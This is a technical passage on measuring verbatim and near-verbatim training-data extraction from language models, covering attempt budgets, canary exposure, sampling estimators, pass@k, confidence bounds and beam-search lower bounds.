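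The comparison often overstates how well hidden the text is, since a memorised suffix tends to recur. In 40 attempts, a suffix with a p_z of 0.162 should appear six or seven times, and an attacker could reasonably guess that a 50-token passage which keeps returning word for word is genuine. Repetition doesn't prove that it is, because for the passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the most frequent output of Llama 1 13B would often have been the wrong version. Being able to recognise the genuine text matters less in copyright disputes, where the owner of the work can compare the output with the original.

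### Earlier ways of counting guesses

Researchers counted an attacker's guesses before anyone proposed the (n, p) definition. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted random strings called canaries in training data and measured how well the model had memorised them. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news. After training, they computed the probability the model gave that sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The canary was the most probable version, about 15 times as probable as the next, which differed from it by one digit.

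A canary's rank is its place in this list, and equals the number of guesses an attacker needs when guessing from the most probable candidate down. Without the model, the attacker would need about 500 million guesses on average. With it, one is enough. Carlini and colleagues report the result on a logarithmic scale, as

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

Halving a candidate's rank adds 1 to its exposure, and first place among a billion candidates gives an exposure of about 30. When the test was applied to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, so roughly one in a thousand of the candidate phrases was at least as probable.

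A canary can rank first and still have a low p_z, because rank compares it only with other strings in the same format, while p_z also reflects everything else the model might write. In the experiment with the random number, the most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed the canary even though it ranked first. *The Secret Sharer* points this out, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), another canary study, measures recovery separately from exposure for this reason. However, a suffix with a high p_z must rank near the top, because few alternatives can be as probable.

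Computing a rank also requires a list of candidates, which is manageable for nine-digit numbers but not for every possible 50-token continuation. As a shortcut for long lists, Carlini and colleagues fitted a skewed bell-shaped curve to the candidates' log-probabilities and estimated the rank from it. The curve fitted their canaries almost perfectly. Hayes and colleagues tried it on ordinary text by generating 1,000 continuations for each of five Enron prefixes. The curve fitted poorly for all five, and the distributions differed so much that one prefix's distribution could not be used for another.

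*ProPILE*, published in 2023, is closer to the (n, p) definition. It prompts a model with some of a person's details, such as a name and an email address, and calculates the probability that the model supplies another, such as a phone number. Kim and colleagues then report the share of people for whom this probability is above 1/k, and describe them as the people whose data the model is likely to reveal within k queries. For k = 100, a probability of exactly 1/100 gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Their measure is therefore almost the same as an extraction rate with n = k and p = 0.63, except that the prompt is a template instead of the true prefix. When the measure is 1%, Kim and colleagues say that 100 queries will extract the details of about 1% of people. This is too definite, because people just above the cut-off have only about a 63% chance of being exposed, and some people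 below it will be exposed too.

### Who should choose the values?

Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values for n and p, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage of the definition. They argue that a reasonable choice depends on the kind of information the model might repeat. For example, a developer might release a model that readily repeats stock phrases, but not one that repeats personal details as readily.

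It also lets a developer choose a flattering number. Melis and colleagues measured two top-k rates on Enron emails, 1.4% and 6.8%, changing only the cut-off, from 0.5 to 0.01. With p = 0.5, those cut-offs correspond to budgets of one attempt and 69 attempts. A developer could accurately report either rate.

*Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?*, a workshop paper, argues that arbitrary parameter choices strongly affect the rates reported for extraction methods. Newer methods have more of these parameters because they allow different prompts and approximate matches. The paper proposes estimating each method's false positive rate, meaning how often it labels text as memorised when it is not, and comparing methods at the same rate. Stronger attacks often found more memorised text but also tended to produce more false positives. Some attacks that needed a lot of compute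 extracted less than simple ones once the false positive rates were equal.

The objection is a good one against a single headline figure, but it is weaker against a graph of the extraction rate at every cut-off τ, because each pair of n and p reduces to a value of τ and readers can look up the pair they prefer. Hayes and colleagues publish such graphs. These graphs still depend on the choice of prefix length, decoding scheme and test passages.

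Controlling false positives does not remove the need to choose a budget either. A phone number with a p_z of 0.00001 is unlikely to appear in 1,000 attempts, but it may still be far more probable than if the model had never seen it, which would be evidence of memorisation. A common legal disclaimer may appear on every attempt even if the model has not memorised any particular document.

Cooper and colleagues have moved towards treating evidence of memorisation and the practicality of extraction as separate requirements. In their study of books, they chose 0.001 as a cautious cut-off for scientific evidence of extraction. They noted that a legal test might need a different cut-off, since the practical risk may be small if a single copy takes thousands of prompts. Their July 2026 definition of extractable memorisation has two conditions. The text must be more probable than comparable text the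 model never saw, and the model must produce it within n attempts with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. A passage must clear the cut-offs for both conditions, so the higher one decides the result. This is usually the cut-off implied by the attempt budget when the suffix is long, but it may be the cut-off for evidence when the suffix is short, because models can often guess short suffixes.

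Cooper and colleagues applied both conditions to *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B. They used a budget of 100,000 attempts and a 95% chance of success, so a suffix needed a probability of at least about 0.00003 to fall within the budget. Suffixes that met the condition for evidence covered 68.5% of the book, but those that also fell within the budget covered only 12.3%. A suffix at the bottom of the larger group, with a probability of 10⁻²¹, would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

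They offer 100,000 attempts as an example of a realistic budget. That is sensible for someone using a commercial service, but low for an attacker with a copy of the model and plenty of hardware. The several hundred billion tokens that Nasr and colleagues generated in their 2023 attack would allow billions of 50-token attempts at a single passage.

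## Estimating extraction by repeated generation

A tester can estimate p_z, the probability that a single attempt reproduces the target suffix, by behaving like a persistent user. The tester prompts the model with the same prefix M times and counts the continuations that match the suffix exactly. If c of them match, the estimate is

p̂ = c / M.

M is separate from the attempt budget n. The tester draws M samples to estimate the chances of a user who has n attempts.

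The estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the tester repeated the whole experiment many times, the results would average out at p_z. A single experiment can still be far off. Each sample counts as 1 with probability p_z and as 0 otherwise, so it has a variance of p_z(1 − p_z). Averaging M independent samples divides this by M:

variance of p̂ = p_z(1 − p_z) / M.

The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true probability. For the Pythia 12B passage with a p_z of 0.162, 100 samples give a standard error of 0.037 and 10,000 samples give 0.0037, so reducing the error tenfold requires a hundred times as many samples.

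An error of 0.037 hardly matters for that passage, but it is 37 times as large as a p_z of 0.001. Cooper and colleagues (March 2026) calculate how much sampling is needed when matches are rare. Their formulas are for near-verbatim matches, and an exact match is the special case that allows no edits.

### How many samples are enough

It takes far fewer samples to see a passage once than to measure its probability. All M samples miss with probability (1 − p_z)^M, so the number needed for one hit follows from the formula for attempt budgets. Measuring p_z takes more because the standard error has to be small compared with p_z itself. For a relative standard error of η, the tester needs

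M ≥ (1 − p_z) / (η² p_z).

| p_z | Samples for a 50% chance of a hit | For a 95% chance | For a 99.5% chance | For a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 51 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 528 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 5,296 | 99,900 |

The last column corresponds to about 100 hits for every passage. When p_z is small, the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of hits, so an error of 1% requires about 10,000 hits, or about 10 million samples at a p_z of 0.001.

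With 2,995 samples and a p_z of 0.001, a tester should expect three hits. About nine times in ten, the count will be between one and six, which gives an estimate of p_z between 0.0003 and 0.002. A count in that range shows that the model can produce the passage but gives a poor estimate of how often it does.

Many studies only need to know whether p_z is above or below a cut-off τ. The closer p_z is to τ, the more samples this takes. Suppose τ is 0.001 and the tester accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. Distinguishing a passage with a p_z of 0.01 from one at the cut-off takes about 630 samples, with three or more hits counting as "above". At a p_z of 0.002 it takes about 16,000, and at 0.0011 about 1.1 million. Halving the distance to the cut-off roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, and no number is enough for a passage exactly at the cut-off.

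The tester doesn't know p_z beforehand, so can't tell which of these figures applies. One option is to sample in stages and stop early for passages that are clearly on one side of the threshold. This saves many samples on passages with a high p_z, but far fewer on passages the model never reproduces, such as most of the Enron emails under top-k sampling, because the only evidence that their p_z is low is a long run of failures.

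### When nothing matches

A hundred consecutive failures are weaker evidence than they seem that a model will not reproduce a passage. The estimated probability of extraction is zero, and if the tester computes the standard error from that estimate, it is zero too, which suggests more certainty than the data support.

A better summary is the largest p_z that is still reasonably compatible with the failures. The 95% upper limit u is the value at which M failures in a row would have a probability of exactly 5%:

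(1 − u)^M = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/M).

For M = 100 this gives 0.0295. A user who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly generate a passage with this p_z at least once, so 100 failures provide very little evidence about what such a user could extract.

For larger M, the limit is close to 3/M, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, it is about 0.003. Ruling out a p_z of 0.001 takes 2,995 failures, the same number as in the table, because both calculations find the number of attempts at which the probability of seeing only failures falls to 5%. The developer in the earlier example, who allows 1,000 attempts per user and accepts a 1% risk, needs to rule out a p_z of 0.00001, which takes about 300,000 failures for each passage.

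The limit also applies to one passage at a time. If 10,000 passages all had a p_z of 0.03, about 480 would show no match in 100 samples, and a tester who reported those 480 as safe would be wrong about all of them.

A single match leaves nearly as much doubt about p_z. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for small counts, gives the range of p_z values compatible with the result at a chosen confidence level. For one match in 1,000 samples, the 95% interval is 0.000025 to 0.0056, so the top of the range is about 220 times the bottom.

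Cooper and colleagues use Llama 2 7B and a passage from *The Great Gatsby* to show how slowly the uncertainty in the estimate shrinks. They counted a continuation as a hit if it came within five token edits of the true text, which happened about 1% of the time. After 30 samples, the 95% interval ran from zero to more than 10%. The estimate stabilised only after thousands of samples.

### From a hit rate to a chance of success

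Putting p̂ into the formula from the previous section gives 1 − (1 − p̂)ⁿ as an estimate of the probability of extraction within n attempts. This plug-in estimate is too low on average for any n above 1, even though p̂ is unbiased.

As p_z rises, each further increase adds less to the chance of success, because that chance can't exceed 1. An overestimate of p_z therefore raises the result by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it, so the result is too low on average even though the errors in p̂ average to zero. For n = 2, the average shortfall is exactly p_z(1 − p_z)/M, the variance of p̂.

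Researchers who test models on programming tasks met the same problem. They often let a model try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python, and tested it on 164 handwritten problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The measure is known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. (It has nothing to do with the k of top-k sampling.)

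The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any passes, but the result for each problem is then a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem instead, for budgets of up to 100 attempts, and calculated how often a random selection of k from those 200 would contain at least one success. In the notation used here, with M samples, c hits and a budget of n, their estimator is

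1 − C(M − c, n) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. If fewer than n samples failed, every selection contains a success and the estimate is 1.

Suppose a tester draws four samples, one of which matches, and wants to estimate the chance of at least one match in two attempts. Four samples form six possible pairs, and three of those pairs include the match, so the estimate is 3/6, or 0.5. The plug-in formula gives a lower estimate, 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, because it in effect samples with replacement, so both attempts can draw the same failure.

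One example can't show a bias, which is a matter of averages. If p_z is really 0.5, the true chance of success in two attempts is 0.75, and four samples can turn out in five ways:

| Hits in four samples | Probability | Plug-in estimate | Pass@k estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0.9375 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.6875 | 0.75 |

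On average, the pass@k estimate equals the true value. Chen and colleagues prove this by summing over every possible count, but a shorter argument also works. The n samples in any given selection all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The fraction in the formula is an average over all such selections, so its expected value is also (1 − p_z)ⁿ.

With large numbers, the two counts in the fraction become too big for ordinary computer arithmetic. An equivalent form that avoids them is 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − n/i) for every whole number i from M − c + 1 to M. In the example with one hit in four samples, i takes only the value 4, so the answer is 1 − (1 − 2/4) = 0.5.

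The bias is small when M is much larger than n, and serious when the two are equal. With 100 samples, a budget of 100 attempts and a p_z of 0.01, the true chance of success is 0.63, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.47. When Hayes and colleagues estimate extraction by sampling, they use n as both the number of samples and the attempt budget, so their sampling procedure has this bias. Their published extraction rates don't, because those come from exact scoring. For inexact matches with a small budget, Hayes and colleagues suggest drawing more samples than the budget, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

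An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. When M equals n, there is only one way to choose n samples from M, so the pass@k estimate is 1 if anything matched and 0 otherwise. When M is smaller than n, the estimator is undefined and no other unbiased estimator exists, because the expected value of any estimate from M samples is a polynomial in p_z of degree at most M, while the probability being estimated has degree n. A tester with 100 samples who wants to estimate the probability of success in 1,000 attempts therefore has to extrapolate and accept some bias.

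The estimator also requires independent samples from a single prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises code evaluations that misuse it by counting the test cases run on one program instead of the programs sampled. The corresponding mistake in extraction would be to pool samples from different prefixes and treat them as repeated attempts at one passage.

### Averages need fewer samples than single passages

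Sampling works much better for estimating extraction across a collection than for a single passage. If a tester generates one continuation for each of 10,000 passages, the share that match is an unbiased estimate of the average p_z, although each continuation gives almost no information about its own passage. If that average is 1%, the standard error is at most 0.1 percentage points. For larger budgets, averaging the pass@k estimates over passages gives an unbiased estimate of the share of text a user would obtain in n attempts per passage.

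The extraction rate counts the passages whose p_z reaches a cut-off, so the tester has to classify each passage instead of taking an average of this kind. With 100 samples per passage and a cut-off of 0.001, a single match already gives an estimate of 0.01, so the tester flags every passage that is matched at least once. Suppose a collection has 200 passages with a p_z of 0.002, 2,000 with a p_z of 0.0002, and no others that the model can produce. Only the first 200 are above the cut-off. On average, the tester would flag about 76 passages, roughly 36 from the first group and 40 from the second. The reported rate would be less than half the true one, and more than half of the flagged passages would actually be below the cut-off.

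Exact scoring removes this problem, but the choice of passages still adds uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues therefore put Clopper–Pearson intervals around the rates in their July 2026 paper, even though their method involves no random generation. The greedy rate of 0.74% for OLMo 2 32B comes from 37 successes among 5,000 Wikipedia passages, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.0%. A tester can narrow the interval only by testing more passages.

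### The cost compared with exact scoring

For exact matches, a tester who can see the model's token probabilities doesn't need to sample, because teacher-forced scoring gives p_z in one pass over the passage. Cooper and colleagues compare the computation each method needs in token evaluations, meaning tokens the model has to process. Exact scoring takes 100 token evaluations for a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.

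Drawing M samples requires processing 50 + 49M tokens. The model processes the prefix once and can reuse the stored result for every sample. That first pass also gives the probabilities for the first new token, so each sample needs only 49 more steps of one token each.

| Method | Token evaluations per passage | Multiple of exact scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy test | 99 | 1 |
| Exact scoring | 100 | 1 |
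| 1,000 samples | 49,050 | about 490 |
| 3,000 samples | 147,050 | about 1,470 |
| 100,000 samples | 4,900,050 | about 49,000 |

These figures flatter sampling a little. Standard generation software reads the prefix again for each batch of samples, which can nearly double the total.

A study that draws 1,000 samples of 50 tokens for each of 10,000 passages has to generate 500 million tokens. Exact scoring needs 10,000 passes, or a million token evaluations, the same amount of work as the four-minute run on Pythia 2.8B described earlier. At the same speed per token, the sampling study would take about a day. Its estimates would still be poor at low p_z, since 1,000 samples often miss a passage with a p_z of 0.001 altogether. Raising M to 100,000 would fix that but require 49 billion token evaluations.

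Actual running times can differ even more than these counts, because generating tokens one at a time adds some overhead at each step. Cooper and colleagues note that this overhead matters most for small models. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the arithmetic for each token dominates, and running times come close to the ratios in the table. Text length hardly affects the comparison here. The computation for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, grows with length, but at 100 tokens it adds only about 0.4% to the rest of the work for Llama 2 7B.

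Sampling also has to start again whenever the decoding scheme changes, while exact scoring can reuse the stored logits. This matters because the best settings depend on the attempt budget. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100. A higher temperature makes the output more varied, which helps when only one attempt has to succeed. A tester looking for the worst case would have to generate new samples at every setting.

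### Do the two methods agree?

Hayes and colleagues checked the exact calculation against sampling on 250 Wikipedia passages from the training data of Pythia 6.9B. They generated 1,000 continuations for each prefix, which comes to 12.5 million tokens if each continuation was 50 tokens long. They used the share that matched the suffix to estimate the chance that it would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts. They plotted these estimates against the values computed from the exact p_z and report that the two match.

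The one-pass calculation gives p_z exactly, apart from rounding, and sampling approximates it. The paper reverses this relationship by describing the calculation as a close approximation to sampling. Probability theory predicts that the two methods will agree, so the experiment mainly tests the code. It would expose a mistake such as applying the temperature in one method but not the other.

The check is also more demanding for some passages than for others. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of success is above 99% for any p_z above about 0.005 and below 10% for any p_z below 0.0001. Most passages probably fall in one of these two ranges, where rough agreement is easy. Between them, the plug-in bias should be visible. For a p_z of 0.001, the sampling method should average about 0.47 against a true value of 0.63, with estimates varying widely from passage to passage. Values of p_z far below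 0.001 are too small to estimate from 1,000 samples, so the only support for exact scoring there is mathematical. That seems sufficient, because the formula is just the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities.

### Where sampling is still needed

Testers can't use exact scoring when a service returns only text, so they have to sample and pay for every request. Testing for 1,000 passages with 3,000 samples each takes three million requests, and the model may change before they finish. The hit rate would then combine results from different versions of the model.

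Some services also filter the model's output before it reaches the user. If a filter blocked every output containing 50 consecutive tokens of known training text, the Pythia passage would still have a p_z of 0.162 according to the model's probabilities, but no user would receive it word for word. A hidden instruction added to the prompt can also change the outcome. Sampling from the complete service measures what reaches users, while scoring the bare model measures what the filter has to block. A developer has reason to want both numbers, since the filter may fail or somebody may obtain the model without it.

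In the remaining cases, more than one output counts as a match. If a few wrong tokens are acceptable, the tester needs the total probability of all acceptable variants, and there are usually far too many to score one at a time. Sampling avoids this problem because the tester only has to count the outputs that are close enough to the target. The same applies when any training text counts as a match, not just one known suffix.

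Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured this last kind of reproduction. They sampled ten continuations for each of 1,000 prompts in every prompted setting, using three models with public training data, and searched the full training collection for each output. They could not score a target suffix in advance because no single suffix was the right answer.

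If none of a prompt's ten samples matches, the 95% upper limit on its probability of a match is still 26%, so ten samples give only a rough estimate for a single prompt. But the study reports averages over prompts, and ten samples per prompt are plenty for that. The main uncertainty then comes from the choice of prompts, which Barmina and colleagues estimate with a bootstrap. They redraw the set of prompts at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, recalculate the average each time, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

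When prompts are resampled, each keeps its ten continuations, because continuations of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where every prompt either always or never produces a match, ten continuations carry no more information than one. In that case, treating all 10,000 outputs as independent would make the interval about a third of its proper width.

### Cheaper estimates of rare outputs

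Sampling is inefficient for rare events because nearly every sample is a miss. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for alternatives to sampling in a different problem. They draw random *inputs* from a specified distribution and estimate how often the model's top-ranked next token is a particular unlikely one. They chose target tokens so rare that ordinary sampling, with the computation allowed, would be expected to find less than one case.

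Two of their four methods use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, one that makes the rare output more common. To correct for this, the tester counts each hit as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of the input x under the original and new distributions. A hit on an input that the new distribution makes a hundred times more likely counts as a hundredth of a hit. The average remains unbiased, and with a well-chosen Q it varies much less. The other two methods use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, to extrapolate to cases too rare to observe.

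*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Its method, GA-AMLS, also works on activations instead of searching through possible texts.

In both papers the input is random, decoding is greedy and the target is one token, whereas in extraction the prefix is fixed, sampling is random and the target is a whole passage. No published study seems to have applied these methods to extraction. For exact matches there would be no point, since teacher-forced scoring can be seen as the limiting case of importance sampling. If the new distribution always produces the target suffix, then Q is 1 and every sample is a hit that counts as exactly p_z, so one sample gives the answer with no error.

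Importance sampling could in principle help with inexact matches, by steering generation towards the true text and reweighting the results. But if the steering method missed some likely variants, correcting the estimate would take a great many samples, and until then the results might not reveal the problem. Computing the weights also requires the model's probabilities, so a tester who sees only text could not use this method. Researchers have applied a method that needs less computation to inexact extraction, the beam search of Cooper and colleagues, whose lower bound takes 1,030 token evaluations per passage. Twenty samples would take the same amount of computation, but would have only an 18% chance of producing at least one match if the total probability of the acceptable variants were 0.01.

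## Near-verbatim extraction

A model that reproduces a 50-token passage but leaves out one comma fails the exact-match test. The single-attempt probability, p_z, has the same weakness because it excludes every output that differs by a comma, a space or the style of a quotation mark.

Differences in punctuation alone can bring p_z close to zero. In March 2026, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on passages from *The Great Gatsby*. For one passage, the output typically differed from the target by a space after a dash ("money— that" instead of "money—that"). The passage had a p_z below 0.001, so it was not extractable by the usual cut-off. But the model had at least a 77.7% chance of producing it with slight changes of this kind, and any reader would say the model had reproduced the passage.

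Some researchers have allowed for small differences since the early prefix tests, when Lee and colleagues accepted near-matches. This is easy with greedy decoding, which produces only one output to compare with the target. Sampling can produce a great many slightly different versions of a passage, and each may be fairly improbable even when the model is very likely to produce one of them.

### Two ways to count differences

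A tester who accepts near-matches has to decide how to measure distance. Two standard measures count differences in tokens:

- Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length have different tokens.
- Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of edits that turns one sequence into the other, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token.

Hamming distance and Levenshtein distance agree when a model replaces one token with another, such as a comma with a semicolon, but they can disagree widely when it leaves a token out. Suppose the target is "However, the rain fell all night", where each word or punctuation mark is one token, and the model omits the comma. Because the test compares outputs of a fixed length, the model also writes one extra word at the end, such as "long". The Hamming distance is then 6, because every token after "However" differs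 from the target token in the same position. The Levenshtein distance is 2, because inserting the comma and deleting "long" restores the target.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | However | , | the | rain | fell | all | night |
| Output | However | the | rain | fell | all | night | and |

After the first word, every token is one place early, so the Hamming distance is 6. The Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting the comma and adding "and" turns the target into the output.

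For sequences of equal length, the Levenshtein distance is never greater than the Hamming distance, because replacing each mismatched token is always one way to turn one sequence into the other. At the same tolerance, a Levenshtein test therefore accepts every output that a Hamming test accepts, and usually more. Because the length is fixed, each deletion needs an insertion to balance it, so a dropped token usually counts as two edits. A tolerance of five edits covers two dropped commas and one changed word, but generally not three dropped commas.

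Neither measure accounts for meaning. Among the greedy failures that Hayes and colleagues describe, the output with the wrong Olympic year is five token edits from the true text and the one that misplaces a Polish village is two, so a tolerance of five would accept both. That tolerance is reasonable for testing whether the model reproduces most of a Wikipedia article's wording, but it makes no sense for a phone number, where one wrong digit makes the output useless to an attacker. It would also accept any output for a four-token name.

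### Adding a tolerance to the definition

Hayes and colleagues add a third number to their definition of extraction. The tolerance, ε, is the greatest distance from the target suffix s at which an output still counts as a match. With G₁(x), …, Gₙ(x) again standing for n independent continuations of the prefix x, a passage is (ε, n, p)-discoverably extractable if

Pr(distance between Gᵢ(x) and s is at most ε for at least one i) ≥ p.

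An attempt now succeeds if it produces any of the acceptable continuations. A single attempt can produce only one of them, so the chance of success is the sum of their probabilities. This sum is the near-verbatim extraction probability:

p_z(ε) = the sum of Pr(v | x) over every sequence v, of the same length as s, whose distance from s is at most ε.

When ε is 0, the only acceptable sequence is s itself, so p_z(0) equals p_z. The earlier formulas for attempt budgets and probability cut-offs still apply, with p_z(ε) in place of p_z.

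The definition lets the tester choose the distance and tolerance. In their main experiments, Cooper and colleagues use Levenshtein distance and allow five edits in a 50-token suffix. They count a passage as extractable if its near-verbatim probability is at least 0.001, the same cut-off they use for exact matches.

### Too many near-matches to score

One pass over the true passage gives p_z, but computing p_z(ε) generally requires a separate calculation for each acceptable variant, because changing one token alters the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

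There are far too many variants for this. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each position in a 50-token suffix has 31,999 possible substitutes. One substitution can go in any of 50 positions, and two can go in any of 1,225 pairs of positions. The number of sequences within two substitutions of the target is therefore

1 + 50 × 31,999 + 1,225 × 31,999² ≈ 1.25 trillion.

Hayes and colleagues give 39,200,000 variants for two substitutions, but they multiplied 1,225 by 32,000 once instead of twice. The correct figure is 1.25 trillion. At the speed of the four-minute run on Pythia 2.8B described earlier, scoring that many variants would take about nine centuries for a single passage. There are about 7 × 10²⁸ sequences within five substitutions, and a Levenshtein distance of five allows even more.

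Nearly all of these sequences are nonsense, such as the target with "jazz" in place of "the", and add almost nothing to the sum. Top-k sampling gives most of them zero probability, but with k = 40, up to about two million sequences within two substitutions of the target could still have some probability.

Sampling avoids listing the variants, but a reliable estimate near the cut-off takes about 100,000 samples per passage. A method that uses less compute would have to find the few variants that account for most of the probability.

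### Searching for the probable variants

Cooper and colleagues do this with a modified form of beam search, which they call decoding-constrained beam search. It ranks partial continuations by their probabilities under the decoding scheme that a user would sample from. With top-k sampling, k = 40 and a beam of 20, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prefix. Keep the 40 most probable next tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and store the best 20 as partial continuations.
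2. Run the model on each of the 20, and extend each with its own 40 most probable next tokens. This gives 800 candidates. The probability of each is that of the partial continuation multiplied by the rescaled probability of the new token.
3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the continuations are one token short of the full length. Extend them once more, and this time keep all 800.
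5. Measure how far each of the 800 is from the target suffix, and add up the probabilities of those within the tolerance.

The search looks for the output the model is most likely to write, without using the target training text. In the last step, the tester checks how much of that output is close to the target.

An invented example shows what the method finds and what it can miss. The target is "mat and slept", the tolerance is one edit, k = 2 and the beam width is 2.

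| Length | Candidates and their probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "mat" 0.6, "rug" 0.4 | Both |
| 2 | "mat and" 0.42, "rug and" 0.36, "mat then" 0.18, "rug then" 0.04 | "mat and", "rug and" |
| 3 | "mat and slept" 0.336, "rug and slept" 0.27, "rug and purred" 0.09, "mat and purred" 0.084 | All four |

Three of the final four continuations are within one edit of the target, and their probabilities add up to 0.69. The search missed "mat then slept", which is also within one edit, because it discarded "mat then" at the second token. If "slept" has a probability of 0.5 after "mat then", the missing continuation has a probability of 0.09, and the true near-verbatim probability is 0.78.

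Apart from rounding, the result is a lower bound on p_z(ε). It is the sum of the exact probabilities of the continuations in the final list. These continuations are all distinct, so their probabilities are some of the terms of p_z(ε), and the missing terms cannot be negative. Repeating the search gives the same result, whereas repeated sampling gives a spread of estimates.

The final list also gives an upper limit on the near-verbatim probability. In the example, the four final continuations have a total probability of 0.78. If the remaining 0.22 all belonged to acceptable variants, the near-verbatim probability would be 0.91. This limit is usually too loose to be useful. The search can therefore prove that a passage meets a cut-off, but it can rarely prove that a passage falls below one, which is what a developer needs to show that a private record is safe.

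### Why memorised text tends to survive

A lower bound of zero would be correct for every passage but uninformative. The method is useful because a continuation probable enough to matter has to rank near the top of the model's predictions at almost every token.

In a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001, at most nine tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less, because ten such tokens would bring the product below 0.001. The other 41 or more have probabilities above 0.5, so each must be the model's first choice. By the same reasoning, at most two tokens can rank below tenth. Beam search looks for this kind of continuation.

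The search never discards a continuation whose full probability is above 1/21, or about 0.048. At most 20 partial continuations of the same length can have probabilities above 1/21, because 21 of them would total more than 1. Any partial continuation above that level is therefore among the best 20, which the search keeps. A partial continuation is at least as probable as any complete continuation it leads to, so if the complete continuation is above 1/21, every partial version of it is too.

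Below that level there is no guarantee, and in most extractable passages no single version reaches it. Suppose the first token of a 50-token target suffix has a probability of 0.002 and ranks 30th, and each of the other 49 has a probability of 1. The passage has a p_z of 0.002, twice the cut-off, but a search with a beam of 20 discards it at the first step. The search also loses probability when a passage has many acceptable but individually unlikely variants, because the beam cannot hold them all.

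To measure some of this loss, Cooper and colleagues counted the passages whose exact text had a probability of at least 0.001, first with exact, teacher-forced scoring and then using only what the search had found.

| Model and text | Exact scoring | Beam search, exact text only | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, Wikipedia | 0.69% | 0.55% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 13B, Wikipedia | 1.02% | 0.87% | 85% |
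| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 1.61% | 1.42% | 88% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 6.52% | 6.10% | 94% |

The missed passages mostly had low probabilities, and small rounding differences between the two methods may account for a few of them. This check covers only the exact text, because nobody can calculate the full near-verbatim probability. There is an encouraging result for only one passage, from *The Great Gatsby* on Llama 2 7B, where the lower bound was 89.4% of the average estimate from 10,000 samples.

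### The cost, and a version that uses the target

The search takes about as much computation as 20 samples because both methods process 20 new tokens at each step after the prefix, for the total of 1,030 tokens given earlier. Sampling draws one next token from each set of probabilities, while beam search uses all 40 candidates, so the same work yields 800 continuations with known probabilities instead of 20 random ones. Beam search needs some extra bookkeeping and, for the model's stored results, about 20 times as much memory per passage as greedy decoding. Wider beams brought only marginal gains in the experiments.

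The basic search can waste places in the beam on continuations that already differ too much from the target. A second version removes a partial continuation as soon as no ending could bring it within the tolerance. For Hamming distance, this only requires a running count of mismatches. For Levenshtein distance, the program compares the partial continuation with prefixes of the target that are up to ε tokens shorter or longer than it, and removes it if all of them are more than ε edits away.

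The lower bound remains valid when the target is used in this way, because the program removes candidates without changing the probabilities of those that remain. Removing candidates also reduces computation on passages the model hasn't memorised. For example, if no acceptable candidate is left after three steps, the search ends after about 110 tokens, close to the number needed for a greedy test.

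This version could in principle do worse than the basic one, because a newly admitted candidate may push out another that would have ended closer to the target. Cooper and colleagues construct such a case, but in their experiments this version consistently gave a bound at least as high as the basic one did. It also requires the tester to choose the distance and tolerance in advance, whereas the final list from the basic search can be checked later against any measure of similarity, including ones based on characters or shared phrases.

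### One sentence from *The Great Gatsby*

The sentence about "careless people" shows how widely a model can spread its probability over versions of one text. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B the first 25 tokens and searched for continuations of 32 tokens. These were the five most probable:

| Version | Probability | Levenshtein distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.148 | 1 | 1 |
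| Exact text | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.067 | 2 | 22 |
| Fourth | 0.054 | 1 | 1 |
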